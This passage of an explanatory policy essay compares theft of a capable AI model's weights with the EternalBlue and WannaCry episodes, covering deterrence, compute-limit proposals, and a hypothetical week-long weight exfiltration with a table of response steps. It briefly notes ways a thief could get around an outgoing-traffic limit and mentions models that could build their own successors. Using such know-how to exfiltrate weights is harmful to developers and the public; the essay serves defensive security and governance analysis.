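Attempts at deterrence achieved very little. US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok more than a year after WannaCry, and hackers working for North Korea had little reason to fear an American court. Defensive measures did the most to limit the harm, and hospitals improvised much of their response to the disruption.

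Remedies may be especially useful against a stolen model, because many of them work whichever flaw the attacker uses. A hospital with offline backups can restore its files even if the attacker used a flaw nobody had seen before.

The scheme is meant to help planners find gaps, and it does that for WannaCry. Listing measures doesn't show that they would be enough, though. Bernardi and colleagues don't claim that their examples would be, and Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most such measures work against harm from AI. Bernardi and colleagues want controls on the models themselves as well as adaptation, partly because some damage could become permanent before anyone has adapted.

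### The case for restraint

Barnett focuses more on what happens before a model exists. If nobody can verify that a model is gone, and a few chips can run it, governments have their best chance of controlling it before anyone trains it. He describes an international agreement that would ban training with more than a certain amount of computing power, gather most AI chips in monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He is concerned with models that could cause a catastrophe, help someone build a model that could, or become such a model themselves. He considers the situation almost impossible to reverse once a developer has trained one.

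If developers chose not to build AI models that can find software flaws, it would be like the NSA never writing EternalBlue. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited would still have been in Windows for somebody else to find. Similarly, many old software flaws would remain undiscovered by attackers and defenders alike, but thieves would have no model to steal.

The main difficulty is that a limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, the same training would take about 370 chips in three years. At the fast rate, it would take about three chips in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop research that improves training methods. Toner fears this kind of growing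 intrusion, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

Barnett replies that he wants governments to be able to impose a halt later, not to impose one now. He would have them track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology and talk to China, so that a halt would still be possible if they decided they needed one. He would rather act early because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. That is a good argument for modest steps such as tracking chips, but the same uncertainty could justify almost any restriction. WannaCry and NotPetya are weak evidence for a halt, since most victims recovered and patches worked. The case is stronger for models that could help make a pathogen or rapidly build their own successors, because no software update would protect people from either.

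### A theft noticed after a week

Suppose an intruder starts copying a terabyte of weights from a developer whose unreleased model is very good at finding software flaws, and the security staff notice seven days later. That would be quick compared with Trenchant, which took about two years after Williams began selling its exploits to learn that a foreign broker had part of one of its products.

If the developer had limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, about 756 gigabytes would have left by then, and three-quarters of a model probably wouldn't work. A thief might get around the limit by compressing the weights or carrying them out on a drive. Without such a limit, the developer would have to assume that the thief had the whole model and was already using it.

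Much of what the developer could do next resembles the response to the theft of EternalBlue.

| After the NSA theft | After the model theft | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw | The developer reports all the flaws its model has found | There may be thousands, and the thief may find others |
| Microsoft wrote a patch | Software makers write patches, with the model's help | Many makers are volunteers with little time |
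| No senior official explained the danger to the public | The developer announces the theft | A general warning need not point attackers to any one flaw |
| Investigators searched for the source | The developer closes the route and protects its newer models | None: finding the thief may not recover every copy |

The warning would probably come too late for many people. If the developer reported the flaws on day 7 and maintainers took two weeks to patch them, their average for serious flaws found by Mythos, the patches would appear on day 21. If owners then installed them as slowly as they installed MS17-010, more than half of the affected machines might still be vulnerable 59 days later, on day 80. The thief might have working exploits within days. The developer could avoid much of this delay by searching for flaws and reporting them before any theft, as Anthropic has done through Project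 Glasswing.

Some of the 2017 response has no equivalent for a stolen AI model. MS17-010 made EternalBlue harmless on every machine that installed it, but a developer cannot release an update that does the same to a stolen model. It can warn health agencies and companies that sell DNA about the biological knowledge in the model, but they have no quick fix to install. If the thief uses the model to build a better one, no vendor can issue a fix. Wasil and colleagues conclude that a government would have few options at this stage and might need an agreement with everyone who had the weights. They would therefore put most of the effort into preventing the theft, by limiting who can reach the weights, keeping them on isolated networks and using intelligence agencies to detect plans to steal them.
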